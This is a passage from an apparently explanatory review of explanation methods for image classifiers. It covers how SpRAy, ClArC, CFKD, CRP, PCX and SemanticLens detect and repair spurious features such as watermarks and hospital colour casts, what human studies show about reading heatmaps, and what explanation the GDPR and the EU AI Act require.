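SpRAy separated photographs with a source tag in PASCAL VOC, where the tag was either present or absent. The watermarks in CelebA Smiling are harder to separate because every photograph has one, and its opacity varies continuously from invisible to solid. The researchers divided the images at the halfway point, so two photographs with almost identical watermarks could have different labels. Follicles has the same difficulty, since many follicles are close to the boundary between small and large.

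Gender is also difficult because a network may infer it from a beard, make-up, hairstyle or the shape of the chin. The relevance can therefore lie in different places in different photographs, and ten exceptions may have too little in common to form a cluster.

The choice of layer had the largest effect on label quality. For Squares, the sixth layer separated bright and dark backgrounds better than the twelfth, while the other datasets usually gave their best results near the end of the network. The researchers found these layers by trial and error. The clarity of the heatmaps did not predict cluster quality either, since readable heatmaps for CelebA often led to poor clusters and less readable ones for Squares often led to good ones.

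Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering algorithms, including k-means, but only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and only occasionally. They suspect that the algorithms failed because the groups differed so much in size. Drawing the boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps worked better, but UMAP often split the large group into several pieces. Someone who did not know how many groups to expect could mistake these pieces for separate strategies.

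The researchers knew which feature they were looking for and could adjust the settings until the clusters matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their results, so an auditor should expect less accurate labels from the same procedure.

### Clusters around other features

Some clusters formed around features the researchers had not planned to study. In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture. By chance, all of these images were in the class without cancer, and SpRAy grouped them together instead of separating the two hospitals' colours. In CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed the background colour.

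These clusters fail as labels for hospital or gender, but they may still be useful to an auditor who is looking for any kind of fault, because a network can exploit a black bar that appears in only one class. Delzer and Bender did not test whether their networks used the bar. It also hides tissue that would otherwise receive relevance, so it could change the heatmap even if the network ignored it. An auditor could test whether a network uses the bar by adding it to images of cancer and checking whether the cancer score falls.

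One artefact can also hide another. An auditor who stopped after finding the black bar would have missed the colour cast, which was the stronger correlation in the dataset. One remedy is to remove the images with the bar and run SpRAy again.

### Would more data help?

The small groups probably made the task harder. With SpRAy's original setting, each heatmap in a class of 500 is linked to seven neighbours, so ten exceptions (2%) can barely form a cluster even if their heatmaps are very similar. In a class of 50,000, 2% would be 1,000 images, and each heatmap would be linked to only 11 neighbours. A larger dataset would also be more likely to contain several similar examples of a complex feature.

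But some larger groups also had poor labels. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the class without cancer had 250 images from each hospital, yet only 71.3% and 64.5% of the images in SpRAy's two groups belonged there. Random labels would have been right about half the time. In Squares, groups of ten were enough for almost perfect labels. The type of feature therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of images.

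The study shows that SpRAy can miss a feature that a network relies on heavily, so an auditor cannot take a lack of suspicious clusters as evidence that a model is sound. Because the study used one network architecture, two-class image tasks and one intended confounder per dataset, it does not show how often SpRAy would succeed on a large commercial dataset with several artefacts.

### Artefacts that nobody suspects

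In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied whether explanations help people who don't know what fault to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images in one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding this signal to images from other classes changed the prediction to the affected class in more than 85% of cases.

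They did not test LRP or SpRAy. They chose the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation as their attribution methods because these had done best in an earlier test. They also tested concept activation vectors and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

The attribution methods highlighted the tag in tagged images when they were applied to a faulty network. But they also tended to highlight it for networks that did not rely on it, which could lead an auditor to report a fault that does not exist. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. LRP probably shares this weakness, because a heatmap shows which region the network used but not whether it responded to that region's sharpness, colour or shape.

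The researchers compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on images without the signal and concluded that the heatmaps did not reveal the fault. Their results are less clear than this conclusion suggests, because the average similarity for three of the four attribution methods was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or close to it on their own scale. The heatmaps did differ, but an auditor who has only the faulty network has nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

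The researchers also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Participants who did not know about the possible fault gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanation methods in this part of the study. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median rating was 2 only among participants who knew about the possible fault and saw results from concept activation vectors.

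These findings apply most directly to people who inspect a few heatmaps, and less to those who use SpRAy to compare heatmaps across a whole dataset. But even with SpRAy, an auditor would probably find it harder to notice a slight blur shared by the images in a cluster than a shared tag.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that the explanations contain more information than people notice. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single heatmap whether the network that produced it was faulty, and tested the classifier on networks it had not seen. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right in 72% to 83% of cases on one dataset and in at least 98.7% on the other. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images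 from unaffected classes that had no artefact, where a person would see nothing unusual.

Cardozo and colleagues also found that heatmaps of pure noise scored almost the same as ideal heatmaps on the earlier similarity measures for unknown artefacts and false alarms. Their own method separated the two, with 51% accuracy for noise and 82% for the ideal heatmaps.

Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on networks they already knew were faulty. An auditor who doesn't know the artefact can't produce such examples, so the result does not give auditors a practical detector. SpRAy doesn't need these examples, but the researchers did not test whether it can detect the same differences.

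### Projecting out the artefact

Once an auditor has found an artefact, the simplest repair is to delete the affected images and retrain the network. Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards the images' useful features, and that retraining can take a lot of computation. As an alternative, they developed class artifact compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that change how an existing network responds to the artefact.

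The ClArC methods start by estimating the artefact's direction in one layer of the network. They need images from a single class, some with the artefact and some without, because a direction estimated from several classes could also capture the difference between the classes. SpRAy's labels identify which images contain the artefact. One way to estimate the direction is to divide the covariance between the activations and the artefact label by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the average activation with the artefact minus the average without it.

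The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a step after this layer that replaces the activations $a$ with

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^T(a - z)$$

Here $v$ is the artefact's direction, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of the images without the artefact. The formula sets the activation along $v$ to the same value for every image and leaves the rest unchanged, so later layers can no longer use that direction to tell images apart.

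Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for the shape of a horse and one for a source tag. Photographs without the tag have average activations of (2, 1), and those with it have (2, 5). The difference is (0, 4), so the unit vector in that direction is $v = (0, 1)$. The correction changes a photograph's activations from (3, 5) to (3, 1), which lowers the tag neuron's activation to the average for untagged photographs and leaves the horse neuron's activation unchanged.

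If the photographs with the tag instead average (5, 5), perhaps because they also show horses more clearly, the difference is (3, 4) and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The repair then changes the same photograph to (0.72, 1.96), which removes most of the evidence for the horse too. It also changes photographs without the tag, for example from (4, 1) to (3.28, 0.04). P-ClArC also makes the same change for every class, although a feature that is misleading for one class may be valid for another.

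The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact's direction to the activations of all images and continues training. The artefact then no longer distinguishes the classes, so the network has to learn to use other features.

### Penalising sensitivity to the artefact

*From Hope to Safety* (2023) introduced RR-ClArC, which leaves the activations alone and retrains the network to respond less to the artefact. It adds a penalty to the usual training error $L_{\mathrm{class}}$:

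$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f \cdot v\big)^2$$

The expression in brackets measures how fast the output changes when the activations move in the artefact's direction. If the slopes for the two neurons are 0.5 and 2 and the direction is (0, 1), the sensitivity is 2 and the penalty is $4\lambda$. If retraining reduces the second slope to 0.1, the penalty falls to $0.01\lambda$. The analyst can apply the penalty only to selected classes.

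In the experiments in *From Hope to Safety*, RR-ClArC gave the best trade-off between accuracy on clean images and on images with the artefact. The paper warns that accuracy on clean images may fall, because the artefact's direction can overlap with that of a useful feature. It also reports that RR-ClArC reduced sensitivity to the artefact more than the two earlier versions did. This result partly follows from the training, which teaches the network to lower almost the same quantity that the test measures.

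A similar concern applies to methods that penalise relevance in unwanted parts of an image. Anders and colleagues cite evidence that training can change a network's heatmaps almost arbitrarily without affecting its predictions. If a developer has trained a network to produce clean heatmaps, an auditor can't treat them as independent evidence that the repair worked.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

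Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) repairs a network by adding training images and does not need group labels. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to an image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, such as a human expert, then decides whether the correct answer has changed too.

Suppose the generator changes a prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark more opaque. The person is still not smiling, so the teacher rejects the new prediction. The method then adds the image to the training set with the label "not smiling", which enlarges the group that had only ten examples. If the generator changes the mouth into a smile instead, the teacher accepts the prediction and the method discards the image.

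CFKD can work even when the artefact and the class always occur together, because it creates the missing combinations. However, someone has to judge the images it generates. Delzer and Bender made four for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. They replaced the human expert with a network trained on data with equal groups. This gave CFKD information the other methods did not have, so the comparison favours it somewhat. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the study is not a fully independent test of it.

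### What the repairs achieved

The next table covers the five settings with usable SpRAy labels. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the accuracies for the four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. All figures are percentages, measured on test images with true group labels.

| Setting | Measure | Before repair | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
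|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squares, symmetric | Average | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| | Worst | 1.8 | 37.3 | 39.7 | 53.6 | 75.2 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Average | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| | Worst | 12.0 | 63.0 | 32.2 | 81.0 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | Average | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| | Worst | 7.3 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 32.6 | 12.6 | 51.2 |
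| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Average | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| | Worst | 42.1 | 65.3 | 32.2 | 54.9 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | Average | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |
| | Worst | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 45.8 | 66.7 |

Across these settings, using SpRAy labels instead of true ones lowered average group accuracy by about three percentage points for both ClArC methods. It lowered worst-group accuracy by about 11 points for P-ClArC and nine for RR-ClArC. These figures understate the disadvantage of relying on SpRAy because they exclude the four settings where it did not provide a full set of usable labels.

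Small differences in the table mean little. For example, RR-ClArC did better on symmetric Squares with SpRAy labels than with true labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. This difference probably comes from chance in choosing and training the repaired network.

P-ClArC worked surprisingly well despite the poor labels for CelebA Smiling. This may be because the method uses only the direction of the difference between the two averages, and random labelling errors shorten that difference without systematically changing its direction. If the mislabelled images shared another feature, such as a similar background, the direction would shift towards that feature.

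On Camelyon17, P-ClArC with SpRAy labels raised average group accuracy from 75.4% to 76.5% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 32.2%. An auditor needs both measures, because a developer who reported only the average could present this as a successful repair. CFKD also failed on this dataset, and the researchers could not work out why, because judging the generated tissue images requires a pathologist.

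CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings. It was also the only method that substantially improved results on both versions of CelebA Blond, by 6 and 11 percentage points.

Delzer and Bender compared these methods with two that need group labels but not explanations. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, which meant 32 images in most settings. Group distributionally robust optimisation gives more weight during training to groups with large errors. Both usually helped less than RR-ClArC and CFKD, but the small groups put them at a particular disadvantage. On asymmetric Camelyon17, deep feature reweighting gave the best average, at 81.8% with true labels and 77.5% with SpRAy labels.

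### Why validation data with the same artefact cannot certify a repair

As the metal token example showed, a network that relies on an artefact can score well on any data with the same artefact. Delzer and Bender therefore chose among the ClArC repairs by average group accuracy on the validation images, but this measure requires correct labels and enough images in each group.

In most of these settings, each rare group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changed the average across the four groups by 12.5 percentage points. The symmetric versions had four such images in total. A network that gets each one right half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. For P-ClArC, the researchers tried at least 52 combinations of layer, class and type of direction. If the results were independent, about three of them would get all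 four images right by chance.

Validation scores sometimes led to a poor choice. For asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC scored best on the validation images when applied after the first layer, but best on the test images when applied after the sixth. For RR-ClArC on Follicles with SpRAy labels, the validation scores were almost useless for predicting which repaired networks would do well on the test.

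Wrong labels make this worse. For symmetric CelebA Smiling, among the 20 RR-ClArC networks with the highest validation scores, one did about as well on the test as the best network repaired with true labels. The repair had therefore worked, but mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a much weaker network.

SpRAy labels also can't reveal an artefact that SpRAy missed. If the clusters separate images by the black bar but not by the hospital's colour cast, a repaired network may be equally accurate with and without the bar and still rely on the colour.

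To check a repair, an auditor needs test images from the rare groups, and the developer must not have used those images for training, repair or selection. Estimating a group accuracy of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 images from that group. If there are too few such images, the auditor can edit existing images to add or remove the artefact.

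## Can a reader tell from a heatmap what the model used?

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but a person still has to work out which features the network used there. If the relevance lies on a face, the network may have used skin colour, skin texture or expression. An auditor checking for discrimination needs to know which of these it used.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates people's ages. For three people of very different ages, the heatmaps highlighted the same area around the eyes. But a closer analysis suggested that the network had used large irises for a child, the visible white of the eye for a younger adult, and wrinkles for someone over 60.

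A heatmap can also make a widespread feature look unimportant. Suppose a red spot on a bird covers 50 pixels with a relevance of 0.04 each, and a dotted pattern covers 2,000 pixels with 0.002 each. The spot is twenty times as intense per pixel, but it contributes 2 to the score while the dots contribute 4. In a real example, the heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, drew attention to the black eye and red stripe on the bird's head, although the dotted texture of its plumage contributed more to the prediction.

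Some features, such as a blur or a colour cast, cover the whole photograph, so a reader cannot identify them from any region of a heatmap.

### One heatmap for each channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the variant of LRP that Delzer and Bender used to obtain their group labels, splits a heatmap according to the parts of the network that the relevance passes through. In an image network, these parts are usually channels, which are groups of neurons in one layer that respond to the same pattern, each at a different place in the image. A concept is a pattern that people can recognise, such as fur or a round button.

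The analyst first runs LRP from the chosen class score back to a hidden layer and adds up the relevance in each channel. This ranks the channels by their contribution to the prediction. The analyst then picks one channel, sets the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero, and continues back to the input. The formula is LRP's general rule with a restricted sum:

$$R_i(x \mid \theta) = \sum_{j \in \theta} \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

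Here $\theta$ is the set of neurons that may pass on relevance. In the earlier network with two inputs, the inputs receive (2, 2) if only $h_1$ passes on its relevance and (6, −4) if only $h_2$ does. The ordinary LRP-0 scores are the sum of the two, so they don't show that $x_2$ supports the output through one neuron and counts against it through the other.

The analyst can apply the restriction in several layers at once, for example to see which simpler patterns in a lower layer contribute to a channel in a higher one. In one network, a channel for animals on branches drew on lower-layer channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

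### Showing what a channel responds to

The separate heatmaps show where each channel's pattern appears, but not what the pattern is. CRP therefore comes with relevance maximisation, which searches a dataset for the images in which the channel received the most relevance. The program crops these images to the relevant part and shows them to the reader, who looks for what they have in common.

An older way to interpret a channel is to select the images that activate it most strongly. This can mislead, because a network may not use everything that activates a channel. Achtibat and colleagues describe two channels in a bird classifier that both responded strongly to green, although the network used one of them to recognise yellow feathers. For a channel in VGG-16, the images with the highest single activations mostly showed the long-haired legs of dogs, while those with the highest relevance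 showed the sea. The sea fits the classes the channel contributed to most, such as scuba divers and tiger sharks.

The analyst has to prepare the examples only once for each network. This took about 50 minutes on a fast graphics card for 50,000 images and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. Explaining a new image by its most relevant channels then took less than a second.

### Does each channel have one meaning?

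Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each channel stands for one concept. They acknowledge that a concept may be spread over several channels or correspond to a direction that combines them. CRP can handle a group of channels by letting them pass on relevance together, but someone has to find the group first.

In one example, a channel in VGG-16 responded to thin white strokes. The network used it to detect watermarks on photographs of safes, whistles and can openers, but also to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. These may all be the same pattern to the network. An auditor would object only to the watermark detection, but removing the channel would stop both uses.

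Four channels in another layer of the same network all responded to buttons, but they did not all affect predictions in the same way. In a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons supported the prediction, and the one for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, the signs of their contributions were nearly reversed. A reader who merged the four channels into one "button" concept would miss how the network tells the two devices apart.

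An auditor cannot always name what a channel responds to. For a Gray Catbird, two of the five most relevant channels clearly responded to grey plumage, but the researchers could not tell what the other three had in common. Naming a channel always requires a person to interpret the example images, so two auditors may describe the same channel differently.

### Comparing a prediction with typical ones

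Even when the channels have names, a reader may not know whether a mix of concepts is normal for the class. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). PCX computes the relevance of every channel in one layer for each training image of a class, giving one list of numbers per image. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the lists as a few overlapping clouds. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical way for the network to recognise that class. SpRAy also groups explanations, but usually by where the relevance falls in the image.

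A new prediction with channel relevances $\nu$ differs from a prototype $\mu$ by

$$\Delta = \nu - \mu$$

Suppose the flamingo prototype has relevances of 4 for red, 3 for feathers and 1 for water, and a new photograph has 2, 3 and 3. The difference is (−2, 0, 2), so the network relied less than usual on red and more on water. The model also calculates how likely a photograph's relevances are for the class, so a program can flag unusual predictions without a person looking at each one.

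Dreyer and colleagues tested how well the prototypes separate eight related animal classes in three networks. Prototypes based on relevance from the epsilon rule assigned 56% to 71% of new predictions correctly, depending on the network, compared with 25% to 42% for prototypes based on average activations. The choice of rule also affected accuracy, as prototypes based on relevance from a composite of rules reached 42% to 57%.

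A prediction can be typical but unsound. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept of the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image, so a photograph with this watermark would count as typical. Another of the network's strategies involved cats, because many of the cartons had cats in them. VGG-16 also mistook a blurred picture for a "Windsor tie" because the class had many low-resolution training images. This would have been hard to see in an ordinary heatmap, but the example images for the relevant channel made the blur fairly obvious.

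PCX treats single neurons or channels as concepts, again for simplicity. The statistical comparison doesn't require the concepts to have names, but if a channel responds to both watermarks and whiskers, two predictions can look alike even though they rest on different features. The method also needs many images. For a layer with 512 channels, it has to estimate about 131,000 different variances and covariances, and an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. The researchers warn that the estimates become unstable when data are scarce.

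### Searching a network by meaning

An auditor can't inspect the examples for every channel when each layer has hundreds, but SemanticLens makes the channels searchable. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect about 30 images that strongly activate a neuron or channel and crop them with CRP. A CLIP-type model, which represents images and text in the same way, turns each crop into a list of numbers. The average of these lists, $\vartheta_k$, represents channel $k$.

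To search for watermarks, the auditor types the word. The same model turns it into a list $t$, and the program ranks the channels by

$$\cos(t, \vartheta_k) - \cos(t_0, \vartheta_k)$$

The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Subtracting the similarity to an empty text, $t_0$, removes the part unrelated to the word. The auditor can then use CRP to see which predictions rely on the channels found. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a search for "person" found a neuron for dark skin, which the network used to recognise steel drums.

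Dreyer and colleagues also used the method to compare a network's concepts with a list of acceptable and unacceptable ones. For oxen, the network used horns and rough fur, but also palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers then generated pictures that contained one or more of the last three features but no ox. Pictures with only one of them almost always scored lower for "ox" than a real ox photograph, but "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for more than half of the pictures with all three. This test is stronger evidence than the labels on the neurons because it measures the effect of these features on the output.

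The search still depends on neurons that have a clear meaning. If half of a neuron's examples are watermarks and half are spider's webs, their average may resemble neither. To detect this, SemanticLens splits the examples into two clusters and subtracts the cosine similarity between them from 1. A value near 0 suggests one meaning, and a value near 1 suggests two unrelated ones. VGG-16 had several neurons with mixed meanings, and vision transformers were generally harder to interpret than ResNets. SemanticLens also selects examples by activation, so it may pick up patterns that the network hardly uses.

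An attempt to repair a skin cancer classifier suggests that labelling neurons may reveal only part of what a network has learned. In one layer of 512 neurons, researchers removed 40 that they had linked to plasters, rulers, reddish skin and similar features. The classifier remained highly sensitive to these features, and adding a red tint to harmless lesions lowered its accuracy by more than 20%. Retraining on images with artificial artefacts reduced the sensitivity much more. Information about redness had probably reached the output through other neurons that the researchers had not labelled.

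The auditor also has to trust the model that names the neurons. Tests by Kauffmann and colleagues showed that CLIP can respond more to text in an image than to the object, so a similar model might name a neuron after a caption in the neuron's example images instead of the pattern it detects.

### What people conclude from explanations

Researchers have tested several times whether people draw the right conclusions from explanations. The most direct test of LRP is in the CRP paper, for which Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16. In the first network's training data, a thick black border appeared only on images from certain classes, so the network learned to rely on it. In the second network's data, the border appeared on every image and was useless for classification. The researchers checked this difference by cropping the border, which lowered the class score by 31% on average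 for the first network and by 0.3% for the second.

The 125 participants had no specialist training and were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. Each group of 25 was given a different kind of explanation. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and had to say whether the border had influenced the prediction. Guessing would have been right half the time.

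| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence in own answers | Perceived clarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

People got about 8 of 14 answers right with LRP and about 11 with CRP, yet they rated LRP the clearest explanation and CRP the least clear. The group with Integrated Gradients did hardly better than chance but was the most confident. An auditor therefore can't judge an explanation by how clear it seems.

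Readers' mistakes only partly explain the result for LRP. The researchers noticed that some LRP and Grad-CAM heatmaps showed a lot of relevance on the border even for the network that did not rely on it. The LRP heatmaps also all came from one composite, which included the positive-only rule, and other rules might have done better.

CRP's advantage is harder to interpret than it appears from the table. The CRP group saw heatmaps for four channels, example images and a short text label for each channel. Software generated the labels, and the researchers edited some of them. Participants may have read in a label that a channel responded to borders. They also knew which artefact to look for, so the study does not show that CRP would help an auditor find an unknown one.

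In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave 54 participants the more open task of acting as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The heatmaps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

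People gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods. They gave a model that relied on the background 2, 2 and 3, so the heatmaps seem to have made people doubt the model but not clearly reject it. They firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. The researchers tested LRP only by computer. Like the other methods, LRP highlighted the background in a network that relied on it, but this does not show that people would have noticed.

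The same paper cites a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues that did show LRP heatmaps to people. The heatmaps helped participants understand an image classifier somewhat, but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. Predicting output is a demanding test, and it is relevant to auditors because they want to know how the model will behave on cases nobody has examined.

In more recent work on SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues studied the example images for neurons that can accompany a heatmap. They asked more than 218 people on Mechanical Turk to judge, for instance, how similar two concepts were or whether one neuron had several meanings. The answers correlated with the computed measures at above 0.74, which supports using the measures to find neurons that are hard to interpret. The study doesn't show that people can use SemanticLens to find a fault, and participants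 did not judge LRP heatmaps.

### Seeing what one expects

People may also accept a wrong prediction because its explanation looks plausible. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 participants each. It compared Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer, with three types of classifier designed to be easier to interpret. It did not test LRP.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps for bird species, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. The other methods gave similar results, and participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every case. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

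The evidence for that cause is incomplete because the study had no comparison group without explanations. The researchers had also hidden the class names, so such a group would have had nothing to judge by. People may simply tend to say yes. In the border study, the accuracy and F1 score reported for LRP imply that participants said the border mattered in about 70% of the cases where it did and about 56% of those where it did not, which also suggests a tendency to say yes.

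A second task in *HIVE* reduced this problem by showing participants four candidate classes with their heatmaps and asking which was correct. With Grad-CAM, participants chose the right bird 71% of the time when the network was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding values that some of the classifiers use. These objections concern the two methods that compare parts of an image with stored examples, and they apply less to the Grad-CAM results. Most of *HIVE*'s participants also knew little about machine learning, which limits all the results. Experienced auditors might do better, but *HIVE* did not test them.

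Asking experts whether a heatmap makes sense does not remove the bias. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused properties, which are whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction and whether the explanation helps a pathologist form a medically meaningful understanding. The paper gives the edge of a microscope slide as an example of a highlight with little medical meaning. That heatmap could be the most useful one in the set for an auditor, because the network may really be using the edge. A heatmap that highlights a tumour may make sense to a pathologist even if the network relied on a colour cast in the same place.

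### How colours change the picture

Software converts relevance scores into colours before a reader sees them. Achtibat and colleagues divide all the scores in a heatmap by the largest absolute score, so that they lie between −1 and 1, then draw positive values in red, negative values in blue and values near zero in white. They did not test how this choice affected readers, but it can hide relevant areas, because one very large score can make the others look almost white.

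A single extreme pixel can hide the rest of the explanation. Suppose most of the relevant pixels have a score of 1 and the highest score is 2. The pixels with a score of 1 appear at half the full colour strength. If one more pixel has a score of 20, they drop to a twentieth and look almost white, although their relevance is the same.

Scaling each heatmap separately also hides differences between heatmaps. If the strongest pixel has a relevance of 6 for one channel and 0.3 for another, both appear full red, and a reader may conclude that the channels matter equally. When Achtibat and colleagues compared the four button channels, they used a common scale, which made the colours directly comparable.

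Even when heatmaps share a colour scale, it is hard to judge the sum of thousands of coloured pixels by eye, especially when one heatmap has a small intense spot and another a large pale area. One of the classifiers in *HIVE*, BagNet, adds up the values in a heatmap for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. Participants could therefore identify its prediction by finding the reddest and least blue of four heatmaps. They succeeded 50% of the time for birds that BagNet classified correctly and 30% of the time for birds it classified wrongly, while guessing would give 25%. An auditor who wants to compare the contributions of two regions should add up their relevance scores instead of comparing their colours.

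## Which explanations does the law require, and can LRP supply them?

In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of some automated decisions about them. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give its main reasons. None of these rules prescribes a technical method. LRP can help identify the factors behind a score, but applicants and courts usually need to know other things too, such as what would have changed the decision or how much it depended on the score.

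### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

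Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears in recital 71 of the regulation's preamble. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still described the existence of a true right to explanation in the GDPR as contested. In February 2025, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision was made and of its result.

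The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract for €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the information she received even showed that her credit standing was very good.

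An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to list a year's scores from the same formula so that she could check the calculation.

The CJEU instead held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and a complex calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it.

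LRP output could fail these requirements in two ways. An unfaithful heatmap, however readable, would not describe the procedure that the company actually applied, and a bare list of relevance scores might be hardly more intelligible than the formula. But Recital 58 allows companies to add visualisations to plain language where appropriate, so a chart of relevance scores could accompany a written explanation.

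The Vienna court had also asked whether the woman must be told how much each variable influenced her score, which is close to what LRP computes. The CJEU did not make this a separate requirement. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible, but left that decision to the Vienna court. The suggestion favours counterfactual explanations but does not make them sufficient in every case.

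### Trade secrets and the reach of the GDPR

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from saying more. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

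LRP needs access to the model, and this procedure could help provide it. A court might let an expert compute relevance scores without showing the applicant the weights. But the procedure only covers information that the company would otherwise have to give the applicant, so the court would still have to decide whether it needs the weights.

The GDPR also covers some decisions in which a credit agency produces the score and another company acts on it. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that the score counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it (see the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee confirm whatever decision follows from the score.

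### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. The duties relevant here apply to high-risk systems. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) gives credit scoring as an example from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that explain its capabilities and limitations. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes interpreting its output correctly and overriding it. Annex IV lists what the provider's technical documentation for the authorities must contain, such as the system's general logic,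 its main design choices and the measures that help deployers interpret its output.

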